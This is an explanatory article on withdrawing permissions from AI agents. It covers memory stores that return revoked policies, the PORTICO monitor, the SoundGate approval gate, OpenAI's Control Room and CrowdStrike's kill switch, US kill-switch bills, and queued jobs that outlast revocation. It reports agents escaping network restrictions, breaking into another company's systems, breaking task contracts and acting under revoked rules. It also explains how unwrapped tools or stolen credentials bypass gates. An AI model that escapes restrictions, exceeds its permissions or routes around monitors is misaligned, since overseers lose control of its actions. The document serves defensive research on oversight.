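| System | When the researchers wrote the records directly | Revocations it recorded from ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned the old policy despite its mark | 4 of 9 |
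| mem0, default setting | Kept the old policy but didn't return it | 0 of 9 |
| mem0, one setting changed | Returned the old policy despite its mark | 0 of 9 |
| langmem | Deleted the old policy | 0 of 9 |
| cognee | Deleted the old policy | 0 of 9 |
| Zep | Offers no way to write a record already marked | 6 of 9, but it hid the marks from applications |

Graphiti and the altered mem0 returned the old policy and ranked it above the new one in all 81 combinations of scenario and model. Shen and colleagues suggest that old policies tended to use more absolute wording, which the search ranked higher. The models chose the unsafe action in 358 of 810 trials (44.2%) with Graphiti and in 341 (42.1%) with the altered mem0.

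The two mem0 setups contained identical data and differed only in whether a search could return expired records. With the default setting, which excluded them, no trial ended in an unsafe choice. Allowing searches to return them made the results worse in 39 of the 81 combinations and better in none. According to the paper's abstract, no system enforces revocation by default, but mem0's default setting did enforce it once the old record was marked as expired. mem0 failed at an earlier step because it never recognised a revocation written in ordinary text.

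The rate of unsafe choices ranged from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, with no clear relation to the models' general ability. This is understandable, because the text didn't show which policy was current. Telling the models to disregard superseded facts lowered the overall rate only from 43.1% to 37.2%. In five scenarios, the instructions explicitly prohibited the unsafe action, but models still chose it in 12.9% of trials. Most of those cases came from one scenario, about deleting backups, and the rate for the other four was 4.6%.

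Excluding marked records from the search reduced the rate to zero in 1,620 trials. An application can exclude these records only if the system has recorded the revocation and lets the application read that record.

### What the proposed guard fixes and misses

Shen and colleagues therefore built a guard that sits between the agent and its store and inspects every search result. It first withholds any record marked as revoked. It then looks for pairs of records that appear to contradict each other, such as by giving different numbers for the same subject, and withholds the older record in each pair. If it can't determine which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version relied instead on the order of the search results. On a store without dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe choices from zero to 100%.

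Where marks existed, the guard worked as well as the simple filter because both read the same marks. Its second step matters when a system has failed to notice a revocation in ordinary text. In those cases, the guard eliminated the few unsafe choices that remained with mem0, which were 5 of 810 with the default setting and 24 of 810 with the altered one. With Zep, it caught only 4 of 14 revoked records and reduced unsafe choices from 364 to 315. Results with cognee and Graphiti were slightly worse than with no defence. Across all the systems, the guard also withheld 22 of 132 current records in these tests, so an agent using it may miss rules that still apply.

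Neither the guard nor the filter can easily handle conclusions the agent has already drawn. Suppose an agent approves an export under the old policy and saves a note of the decision. Because the note is new, the store would not ordinarily mark it as revoked. When the researchers wrote such notes directly into Graphiti, the next agent made the unsafe choice in 71.6% of cases, even though the filter had removed the old policy. Graphiti's normal processing gave some protection. It stored only 43 of 358 notes and marked 21 of those as superseded, but 19 of the 22 that stayed active led to another unsafe choice. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that removing a record isn't enough, and that someone must separately check the summaries, copies and rules derived from it.

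Consulting a second agent helped little when it used the same store. Shen and colleagues had the second agent decide independently what the policy required. In 341 of the 354 cases where the first agent had made an unsafe choice, the second made the same choice.

Shen and colleagues also gave the models imitation tools and compared defences at different points. Without any defence, the models used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs. Filtering the memory reduced this to 8, while a guardrail that refused dangerous shell commands left the number at 62. They conclude that defences should stop a revoked fact where the agent reads it.

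That conclusion is sound for the guardrail the study tested, which refused a command in only 9 runs. The guardrail looked for commands that seemed dangerous and had no record of which permissions the organization had withdrawn. The study didn't test a check that refuses every action without a current permission. Such a check wouldn't depend on what the agent remembers.

### A task contract and its grants

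In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found more research on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it or giving it up. They count permissions and credentials among the things these agents retain, and warn that a saved credential can give access long after the user meant it to expire.

PORTICO, a reference monitor for coding agents, withdraws an agent's handles but leaves its memory alone. Santos-Grueiro built it for *Lingering Authority* (2026) because coding agents often receive broad access for a whole task when they need a particular file for only part of it. In his example, an agent making a small repair to a program has to add an optional timeout, a limit on how long the program waits, to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`. The agent needs the second file only while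 it works on the connection between the two.

Before the agent starts, someone writes a task contract. In simplified form, the one for this repair looks like this:

```
from the start:  read and write src/api.py and tests/test_api.py
                 run the API tests

on request:      read and write src/serialization.py
                 read tests/test_serialization.py
                 until the tests pass, the subgoal is complete
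                 or the phase ends

never:           read notes/packaging.md
                 write requirements.txt
                 connect to any network host
```

PORTICO converts the contract into initial permissions, rules for granting more, rules for ending those grants, and prohibitions that override everything else. The repair then proceeds as follows:

| What happens | PORTICO's response | Can the agent use `src/serialization.py`? |
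|---|---|---|
| The agent starts work | Provides handles for the API file and its tests | No |
| The agent tries to read the packaging notes | Refuses | No |
| The agent requests access to the serialization file | Finds a matching rule and grants the request | Yes, from its next step |
| The agent reads and edits the file | Checks the handle and allows each action | Yes |
| The tests pass | Closes the grant and removes its handles | No |
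| The agent tries an old handle again | Refuses before the tool runs | No |

A successful request creates handles without opening the file. The handles appear among the agent's options at its next step, and the agent uses the file by invoking a tool with one of them. After closure, the handles disappear from those options, but the agent keeps its access to the API file.

After losing access, the agent may still remember the name `src/serialization.py` and whatever it read there. The name alone doesn't let it use the file, because the tools that read and write files require a current handle. If the agent supplies a file name instead, PORTICO either matches it to a handle the agent already has or refuses the request. An old note such as "you may edit the serialization file" can therefore lead to a failed attempt, but it can't restore access.

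### Why an old handle stays invalid

PORTICO's records tie each handle, such as `g0001:r1`, to one task, one resource, one kind of action and one epoch. Each epoch lasts for a single grant and ends when that grant closes. If the agent regains access to the same file, it receives a new handle under a new epoch, and the old handle still fails. In a kernel table, by contrast, an old number works again once its slot is reused.

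The model cannot extend its own access by giving reasons. Its request only selects a rule already in the contract, which PORTICO checks against the current phase of the work and PORTICO's own records. Once a grant has closed, the agent can get another only after a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval or a new phase announced by the software that manages the task. Without this requirement, a misleading comment in a project file could lead the model to claim that it needed the file again, and that claim would be enough to restore access.

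The model cannot close a grant by reporting that it has finished. If it writes "subgoal complete", PORTICO logs the sentence as ordinary text. The grant closes if the task-management software makes the same announcement or if the monitor itself runs a test that passes. If closure depended on the model's report, a model that forgot to report, or that a malicious instruction had misled, could keep its access indefinitely. The agent can still prevent the tests from passing by leaving the code broken, so the contract needs other ways to end the grant, such as closing it when the phase ends.

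*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that delegate work to one another. In the paper's words, "Model output is advisory; the monitor is authoritative." The monitor keeps a table of capabilities, and revoking one also revokes everything derived from it.

A monitor's record also has to survive when the agent restarts from an earlier point. Shah and Kathrotia describe agents that retried a step or resumed after a crash and used a single approval several times, because each attempt received a fresh single-use token. The token issuer solved this by keeping a lasting count of how often the agent had used each approval, since a count in the agent's own history would disappear when the runtime rewound that history.

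A contract for the woman's mail agent could let it read the mailbox from the start but require it to request permission to send. When she presses "revoke" in an app that PORTICO trusts, the monitor closes the grant for sending, regardless of what the agent remembers about Tuesday. The contract should not include sending among the initial permissions, because closing a grant removes only what the monitor has granted during the task.

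### What the experiments measured

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same times but never revoked them. The main tests used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a coding model.

| Attempt after the grant closed | Who chose the actions | Allowed by PORTICO | Allowed without revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use temporary access again | Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
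| Write a file with an old handle | A fixed script | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Change a file or version-control data, or contact a network address | A fixed script | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| The same three kinds of action | Qwen3-Coder 30B, after an instruction to reuse the handle | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

In the ten runs with temporary access, both versions completed every task and stayed within its scope, so revocation didn't interfere with the work in those runs. The clean split between the versions is expected, because the researcher removed revocation from one and then tested for it. These results are good evidence that the mechanism works as designed, including for actions that change files, but they don't show how often an agent would try to reuse old access in ordinary work. Santos-Grueiro calls the scripted file-writing test a check that the system follows its protocol, and he treats repeated runs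 of a scenario as checks on reproducibility rather than as independent samples.

The wider tests used 17 scenarios that tempted the agent with forbidden resources, each run five times. An agent with full access broke the contract in every run, and one under PORTICO never did. A fixed list of permitted tools and paths still led to violations in 82% of runs. These tests had a different limitation, because the same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what the scorer counted as a violation. If a contract wrongly permitted something harmful, the monitor would allow it and the scorer would count no violation. The results therefore show that PORTICO enforced its contracts, but not whether those contracts were good. For the tests of access after closure, Santos-Grueiro scored the results with separate files that the monitor never read.

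He also tried three newer models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, on three tasks each. None broke its contract under PORTICO, but GPT-5.5 broke its contract in two of its three tasks when it had full access. Gemini finished only one task under PORTICO, but it also finished only one with the version that never revoked anything, so revocation probably wasn't why it finished so few.

Finally, he wrote 14 contracts for eight public Python projects, including Flask and Requests. Every setup he compared, including full access, completed all 14 tasks without a violation. This shows that PORTICO can handle the layout of real projects, but there were no violations for it to prevent.

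### Writing a contract that lets the work get done

The most serious practical objection is that someone has to write the contract, and PORTICO enforces any mistakes in it. Santos-Grueiro showed this by altering the contract for the timeout repair. When he removed the rule for the serialization file, the agent couldn't finish. When he moved that file into the initial permissions, the agent had access to it throughout, and there was no grant to revoke. When he added a mistaken rule for the packaging notes, the agent gained access to them.

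A narrow contract can prevent an agent from completing useful work. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs (87%), compared with 180 (97%) for the fixed list of permitted tools. A version that allowed only the initial permissions completed 21%, so the grants restored most of the lost completions. In further tests on real projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of contract and model, while leaving every grant open succeeded in all 42. Some contracts closed a grant too early or gave the agent no trusted way to get it back.

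Santos-Grueiro argues that an unfinished task is at least visible, whereas excess access can go unnoticed when a task succeeds. Accepting some unfinished tasks to prevent excess access is reasonable for an agent that can send mail or change a company's software. It makes less sense for an agent that sorts holiday photographs, where repeated refusals would probably annoy the owner more than a misplaced file. People may also respond to refusals by writing broader contracts. It is safer to add only the missing request, or a trusted event that can renew a grant.

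Templates could reduce the work of writing contracts. Eight templates covered all 70 tasks in one collection and reproduced 35 of 36 contract structures on examples set aside for testing. Those examples came from the same collection, so the result is little evidence that templates would work for e-mail or accounting. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

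A language model could draft the contract, but a mistaken or manipulated model might widen its own access. Shah and Kathrotia describe Progent, a system that limits this risk. A model drafts and updates the rules, an ordinary program enforces them, and an automated solver flags any change that would add privileges, which then needs approval. They also cite work on recording which part of a user's instructions justified each permission. If the woman changes one sentence of her instructions, a system with these records can revoke just the permissions that depended on that sentence.

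### Shell commands and tools outside the monitor

PORTICO has to determine what an action will do before it can compare the action with the contract. This is easy for a tool that reads one named file, but a shell command can combine several programs, and its effects may depend on files that the monitor hasn't examined. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty of permission systems to interpreting commands as the shell will. One of its examples is a supposedly read-only command that runs another program.

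PORTICO extracts the files, network addresses and other effects from commands it recognises. It blocks some patterns outright, such as downloading a script and running it immediately, and requires a person's approval for other commands it can't classify. Santos-Grueiro checked this only on the commands that appeared in his tests, so most of what a shell can do is untested.

Even a permitted command can have wide effects. The timeout contract lets the agent edit and run the API tests, and a test file is a program, so a monitor can't determine from the command alone which files the tests will open. The defence is to run the tests in a sandbox, where the operating system limits the files and network connections available to every program. PORTICO assumes such a sandbox exists and doesn't provide one. For closure to be effective for tests too, the sandbox would need to limit them to files for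 which the agent has a current handle.

PORTICO's guarantee also applies only to tools that pass through it. If the woman is logged in on a browser that isn't behind the same monitor, the agent could still use it to send mail after closure, just as it could after she revoked a token. A call that PORTICO approved just before closure needs another check right before it takes effect, as Zhu and Wang also note.

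The person who revokes a permission should still tell the agent that it is gone. In one set of 20 test runs, PORTICO blocked 67 forbidden attempts, and each blocked attempt uses a step that the agent could have used for permitted work. Once the monitor has closed the grant, a note in the agent's memory can prevent some of these attempts, and losing the note does no harm because the monitor still blocks them.

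## Stop controls in AI agent software and gates placed outside it

Most people who build an agent use an agent framework rather than write a monitor like PORTICO. A framework is a software library that calls the model, runs its tool calls and keeps track of the work. Frameworks have their own controls for stopping an agent. An approval pause makes the agent wait for a person's approval before specified actions. Cancellation ends a run (one execution of a task), and a timeout ends a run at a deadline.

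Suppose the woman asks her agent to call off Friday's dinner, and she has set the agent to ask for her approval before it cancels a restaurant booking. By the time it pauses to ask, she has changed her mind, so she clicks "reject" and assumes nothing has happened. But the agent may have told her guests that the dinner was off while she was still deciding.

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found that this can happen in every framework he tested that can pause before an action. He treats it as a fault in how frameworks handle concurrent work, so it can occur without an attacker or a disobedient model.

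### What an operator expects from a stop

Khan wrote down what he thinks an operator reasonably expects, in four clauses:

1. While a run is paused for a decision, none of its gated actions takes effect.
2. An action that the operator rejects never takes effect.
3. When a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
4. Once the operator has seen that a run was cancelled or timed out, nothing more from that run takes effect.

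An action takes effect at its commit point, such as when a tool hands over an e-mail for delivery. An agent may therefore draft messages during a pause without breaking any of the clauses. The clauses also don't require a run to make progress, so a run that waits forever for an answer satisfies them.

No framework formally promises all this. Khan infers it from the names of the controls, the frameworks' documentation and the advice practitioners give one another. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes its control as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points", where "graph" means the whole workflow rather than one branch.

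### Testing six frameworks without a model

Khan tested the controls with very small workflows that used ordinary functions in place of a language model, so the results depend only on the framework. Each workflow logged when an action took effect, and he decided beforehand what would count as a failure. He got the same results in at least three separate computing environments.

The failure in the dinner example is a sibling leak. Frameworks often run several branches of a step at the same time, and an approval pause holds only its own branch. If the model asks to cancel the booking and message the guests in one step, the framework holds the cancellation and sends the messages. In every failing test, the second action finished before the framework returned control to the program that could deliver a decision, so the woman couldn't have prevented the leak by answering faster.

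Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval pause, to see which actions take effect before the decision. All 577 actions that ran alongside the pause in the same step did. None of the 331 actions on other branches in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the pause on its own branch. So the woman could protect her guests by having the workflow send messages only after she approves the cancellation.

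The framework arguably followed her instructions, since she asked to approve cancellations and not messages. This objection is fair when the two actions are unrelated, because freezing every branch for every question would slow an agent down for no benefit. It is weaker for the dinner, where both actions belong to one plan and she meant to reject the plan. Khan leaves the frameworks' maintainers to decide which behaviours are bugs, and claims only that operators are led to expect something stronger.

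A framework can also repeat an action when a run resumes. Suppose one step pays a caterer's deposit and then asks the woman to approve the menu. Once she approves, LangGraph restarts that step from the beginning, as its documentation describes, and pays the deposit a second time. Three of the other frameworks avoid this by saving the results of finished work.

Khan calls the remaining two failures orphans and zombies. An orphan is an action that takes effect after the operator has seen the run cancelled, and a zombie is one that takes effect after a reported timeout. Whether cancellation works can depend on how the tool is written, which the operator never sees. Python can interrupt a tool written to give up control while it waits, but not one that is blocking a separate thread. In JavaScript, even a tool that gave up control while waiting kept running after cancellation.

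| Framework | Acts during an approval pause | Repeats an action on resuming | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a separate thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | Yes |
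| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no pause before an action | Not tested | Yes | Reports the timeout only after the action has taken effect |

The timeout results aren't strictly comparable. The Python version of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline from the surrounding program. OpenAI's framework passed partly because it doesn't allow its timeout to be set on a tool it can't interrupt. This restriction may annoy programmers, but it prevents them from relying on a deadline that wouldn't be enforced.

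### How often real models trigger a leak

A sibling leak also requires a model to call several tools in one turn. Khan gave five models ten tasks, with 100 runs of each task, and counted how often they called a consequential tool in the same turn as a harmless one, such as a lookup. GPT-4o did this in 14% of the runs in which it called the consequential tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%.

He then connected four models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that were especially likely to produce a leak.

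| Model | Runs in which an action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

Khan's workflow always put the pause on one branch and the consequential action on another, so a leak occurred whenever a model combined its requests. The 18% total therefore measures how often these models combined requests on three selected tasks, not how often approval pauses fail in ordinary use.

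Other results suggest that the rate varies greatly with the task. On a customer-service benchmark that Khan didn't write, the models made 71 sets of requests that included a consequential action, none of which also included a harmless look-up. GPT-4o combined two or more consequential actions in 9 of its 52 sets, while Claude never did. But when Khan chose tasks with two independent consequential steps, such as publishing software and announcing it, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. The frameworks' behaviour doesn't depend on the model, so a model that combines its requests more often would cause more leaks.

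Khan also searched public bug trackers and found 13 reports of closely related failures. Several describe repeated actions, and two describe work that continued after cancellation. None describes an action taking effect while somebody was deciding whether to approve it. An operator might not notice such a leak, or might blame the tool, but for now the evidence comes from Khan's own experiments.

### Why the frameworks' own pause isn't enough

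Khan argues that any framework that runs branches in parallel and pauses only one for approval has three options. It can make the other branches wait before they act, which loses some speed. It can let them act during the pause, which is the leak. Or it can require every action to get permission from a component that tracks the pause and doesn't run on the step's schedule.

Although that component could be part of the framework, Khan puts it in a separate process so that one gate can serve several frameworks and keep working when they are updated. A fix inside a framework would have to be made in each one and kept in every new version.

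A more robust workflow engine solves only part of the problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, which records finished activities so that it doesn't repeat them when recovering from a crash. Temporal didn't repeat the action that came before the approval, but an action on a neighbouring branch still took effect while the workflow waited for a decision. He doesn't count this as a breach of Temporal's guarantees, since its documentation doesn't imply that waiting in one branch pauses the others.

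### SoundGate

Khan's gate is called SoundGate. Each of the agent's tools gets a wrapper, a short piece of code that asks the gate before doing anything with an outside effect. The wrapper sends the name of the run, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs approval. The gate then works through its checks in a fixed order:

```
submit(run, key, needs_approval):
    if the operator has cancelled this run, refuse
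    if the gate has already released this key in this run, refuse
    if the operator has rejected this key in this run, refuse
    if needs_approval, hold the action until the operator decides
    otherwise record the key as released and answer "release"
```

The wrapper acts only if the answer is "release". In the dinner example, the wrapper submits "message guests" with `needs_approval` set to true, and the gate holds the message while the woman considers the cancellation. If she rejects both, neither takes effect, and the gate refuses any retries. If she cancels the run instead, the gate drops everything it was holding. If a leftover thread wakes up a minute later and tries to send the message, the gate refuses it, acting as a fence at the commit point.

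While the gate holds an action for a person's decision, the rest of the agent keeps working. It can still read mail, but it may make plans using information that the decision will soon change.

The third clause depends on well-chosen keys. "Deposit for Friday's dinner" is a good key because the wrapper will produce it again if the framework repeats the step, so the gate can detect the repeat. If the wrapper generates a new key for each attempt, the gate treats each one as a new payment. If two different payments share a key, the gate rejects the second. The woman would probably notice a missing payment sooner than a duplicate, so accidentally reusing a key is safer than accidentally changing one.

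The gate must also verify that a decision came from her. SoundGate can require each approval or rejection to carry a code computed with a secret key, and it then ignores decisions without a valid code. The agent must not have the key, or it could approve its own actions.

### What Khan proved and what he tested

Khan's proofs are about a model of the gate's decision rules, not the program that people would install. One proof covers requests that arrive one at a time. Another shows that the rules hold for any number of runs and actions. A model checker, which explores every state a system can reach, also found no violation in about 75 million states of a version with a few runs and actions.

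To test the real program against the model, Khan fed both the same random sequences of requests, about 12 million operations, and compared their answers and records after each operation. They never differed. He also checked every reachable state of the program with two runs and two actions. A separate tool tried every possible ordering of three small cases in which two threads used the real code at once. Khan describes the comparison as evidence from testing, not proof that the program matches the model.

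The work found two mistakes, both of which Khan fixed. In the first, a program could submit an action that the gate was already holding, this time marked as needing no approval, and the gate would release it. A later approval could then release it again. In the second, a late rejection could mark an action as rejected after the gate had already released it. Ordinary testing had missed both mistakes in a program with only a handful of rules, so finding them justifies the effort better than the absence of errors afterwards does.

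In Khan's tests of the whole arrangement, SoundGate stopped every failure it was meant to stop in all six frameworks. In the 1,200 live runs, when the agent had to go through the gate, no action took effect during a pause. But Khan wrote the gate, the wrappers and the tests, so independent trials on working systems would strengthen the evidence considerably.

### The cost of a check and the tools that skip it

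Khan measured the gate's delay on the customer-service benchmark, with every request approved immediately. Across 20 writes, the gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per write and at most 3.3, in episodes that lasted well over half a minute. That delay is small compared with the time a model takes to respond. The gate refused none of the writes, but 20 are too few to rule out occasional wrong refusals.

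The gate can also write its record to disk before it answers, so that a revocation survives a restart. In a separate speed test with one client, this raised the median time for a request from about 0.05 to 9.7 milliseconds. The woman should accept that delay for sending mail, because without the saved record a crash could undo her revocation, as restarting the mail program did when it reset the disable flag.

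If the gate stops running, the wrappers refuse to act. This protects her, but her agent can't send anything until somebody restarts the gate.

The wrapper takes 22 lines of Python. Finding every tool that needs one is much harder, and Khan calls this the real work of adopting the gate. The gate depends on complete mediation, so a single unwrapped tool, such as a shell, lets an agent bypass it.

Like the flag that the woman moved to a server, SoundGate keeps the record outside the agent's software but relies on code inside that software to check it. Khan assumes honest tools, which is reasonable for faults in a framework's scheduling. But a hijacked agent that holds the woman's mail credential could use it without checking the record.

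The operating system can close much of this gap. Khan ran the five Python frameworks in a confined environment where they could reach the gate but no outside address. A tool without a wrapper then fails with an error the first time it tries to use the network, instead of sending a message unnoticed. He also tested restrictions on files and on communication between programs. But a mail tool confined this way can't reach the mail server either. A real system would need a trusted component outside the confinement to deliver released messages, and that component should hold the credential.

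### What deployed stop controls cut off

Companies have also begun to deploy stop controls of their own. OpenAI announced one in November 2026 for its research systems, where it trains and evaluates models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central system that tracks every research job that uses a model and can stop the model's output. According to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, it works like this:

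1. When a researcher starts a job, the job gets an ID from Control Room.
2. The job includes this ID whenever it asks a model for output.
3. The inference engine, which is the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, it notifies Control Room, and the engines refuse the job's later requests.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often, while the engines are fewer and more uniform. With the check there, a badly written experiment can't bypass the stop. The woman's check was moved from her mail program to the mail server for the same reason.

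The company says output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj attributes the delay to caching authorizations, the same trade-off that lets a mail server accept a revoked token for a while. At two requests a second, a job could make 70 more requests in that time. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this rule already applied to research on the most advanced models at the announcement and was due to cover the rest within days. The same article says OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system. This check matters because an engine that bypassed Control Room would break complete mediation.

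Control Room withholds only new output from the model, so the job's own program may keep running, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. If a model has already written and started a script, refusing the model's next request doesn't stop the script. The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own claim. According to CIOL, the company has published no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have stopped a job.

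CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, sells AI Kill Switch, which lets an authorized administrator stop a running agent, prevent it from restarting and cut off its access to the corporate network. According to DQ Channels, the product currently stops the agent at a gateway, and CrowdStrike plans to add a way to stop it on the computer where it runs. Blocking restarts addresses the problem the woman had when she killed her mail program and the machine started it again overnight, but the block covers only the machines that the administrator selects. Cutting the network connection doesn't cancel the agent's tokens, so a copied token could still work from somewhere else. These descriptions come from CrowdStrike, and the coverage gives no test results.

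Neither product would suit the woman, who wants to stop the sending but keep the daily summary, so she needs to control each permission separately. Cerbos' *The kill switch that never got pressed*, a blog post from a company that sells authorization software, describes giving an agent authority for one task and checking that authority on every call. Revoking the task makes the agent's next call fail, however long the agent has been running. An administrator can also disable one tool for every agent, for example after learning of a security flaw in it. PORTICO can withdraw access to a single file in a similar way, but the blog post contains no measurements to compare with PORTICO's.

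| Control | What it cuts off | What can continue | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoundGate | Actions submitted under a cancelled run | The model's work, and any tool without a wrapper | Khan's own proofs and tests |
| Control Room | New model output for one job | The job's program and anything it has started | OpenAI's description |
| CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch | The agent at a gateway, restarts on selected machines, and access to the company's network | Copies on other machines, and tokens that work from outside | CrowdStrike's description |
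| Permissions for each task, as Cerbos describes them | Later calls under one task | The agent's other tasks, and calls that avoid the check | A vendor's description |

An organization can use several of these controls together. If it suspects one task, it can revoke that task's permissions. If it no longer trusts the agent at all, it can also withhold model output and disconnect the agent from the network.

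### Knowing when to stop an agent, and which one

Ariel Parnes of the cybersecurity company Mitiga thinks stopping an agent is easier than knowing when to stop it. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, he compares a kill switch to a brake, which "doesn't tell you when to press it". The operator still has to notice the harm, work out which agent is causing it and act in time.

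An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 supports him. As Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* recounts, an agent in training got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and there was confusion about whether it should. Someone ended it by hand two and a half hours after the alert. That is more than 250 times Control Room's maximum delay, so a faster switch alone would have saved very little time. Letting the monitor trigger the stop, as OpenAI now does for serious alerts, could have saved much more.

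Hesitating to stop an agent can be sensible when the only available stop is a broad one. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that depend on it. It may also be unclear whether the software vendor or the customer's head of IT has the authority to shut it down.

Narrow revocation makes it cheaper to act early. Suppose that another hour of sending would cost the woman $900 if her agent is misbehaving. If it turns out to be fine, an hour without the whole agent costs her $100, and an hour without only its sending costs $10. Stopping is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm:

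```
p × 900 > (1 − p) × cost of stopping needlessly
```

Here, p is the probability that the agent is misbehaving. If she can only stop the whole agent, she should wait until p is above 10%. If she can stop just the sending, she should act once p passes about 1.1%. Holding messages for review may be even less disruptive, because she can release them later if nothing is wrong.

The calculation assumes that both stops prevent the same harm. If an intruder is also copying her mail, withdrawing only the permission to send isn't enough. She can still withdraw that permission first, because doing so causes little disruption, and withdraw the permission to read if she finds further signs of trouble. A lower threshold will also produce more false alarms, and an operator who gets too many may start to ignore the alerts.

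Narrow revocation doesn't solve the problem Parnes raised of finding the right agent. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew that each agent should have its own identity, separate from that of the person who started it, and permissions specific to its task. He would send its calls through a gateway that looks for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden rise in calls or repeated refusals. He also suggests credentials that expire, so that an unnoticed agent doesn't keep its access forever. With separate identities, as with separate tokens, the woman can see in the log which agent made the suspicious calls and stop only that one.

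### Kill-switch bills in the US Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems.

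According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill generally covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, earn the company at least $500 million a year, and are offered to outside users. The Department of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after certain serious incidents, including a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

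The order would have to be proportionate, with a full shutdown only if the danger justified it. Officials could first require the company to limit access, reduce computing power or disable one capability. The company would carry out the order itself, and the government could check the result through audits and inspections. Because the bill allows partial measures, officials would have less reason to delay than if they could only order a shutdown. But the bill concerns large models and the companies that run them, so it wouldn't require an agent framework's approval pause to hold back a message to the woman's guests.

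The bill was still under consideration in mid-September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and the House was about to leave until after the midterm elections. WLRN also describes a planned Stop Rogue AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop methods for finding agents and keeping them under control. Its guidelines would cover tracking agents and verifying who built them, which is closer to the problem that Parnes raises.

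A separate bill, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but leave its use to the developer. Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track it on 16 September, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul objected that an open-ended rule could cover ordinary uses of AI, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected this because it could cause further delay.

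## Work already under way when a permission is withdrawn

A gate can refuse an agent's later requests, but the agent may already have handed work to another system. Suppose the woman's agent is arranging a weekend away. On Monday it asks a hotel to hold a room, and the hotel queues a job to confirm the booking at 6 p.m. on Tuesday. At noon on Tuesday she cancels the task, and the hotel's system acknowledges the cancellation. She also revokes the agent's token, and the agent's process exits. At 6 p.m. one of the hotel's programs still takes the job from the queue, confirms the room and charges her card.

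The program that ran the queued job never checked the token, because the hotel had accepted the job while the token was still valid. Zhu and Wang use a similar case to show that an acknowledged cancellation, a revoked token and a finished process don't prove that an agent's work has stopped, since a job may still be in a queue.

### What carries a permission onward

Zhu and Wang use the word "carrier" for anything that can preserve a permission, pass it on or act under it.

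| Carrier | How it can act after the woman revokes | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Queued job | A program takes it later, perhaps using the service's own credential | Removing the job, or refusing it when it runs |
| Timer | It starts new work at a set time, perhaps every week | Disabling the timer and dealing with any jobs it has started |
| Webhook, an address that a service calls when something happens | An outside event starts the work | Removing the address and refusing calls already on their way |
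| Reservation | A later step claims the room or money on hold | Releasing the hold, or refusing the step that claims it |
| Derived credential | The agent used its token to get another one | Revoking the second credential, or waiting for it to expire |
| Task given to another agent | That agent keeps working and may have helpers of its own | Refusing its actions, or getting proof that all of them have stopped |

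Timers and webhooks are easy to miss because there may be no job when someone checks. Deleting this week's job does not stop the timer from creating next week's.

### When an earlier check goes out of date

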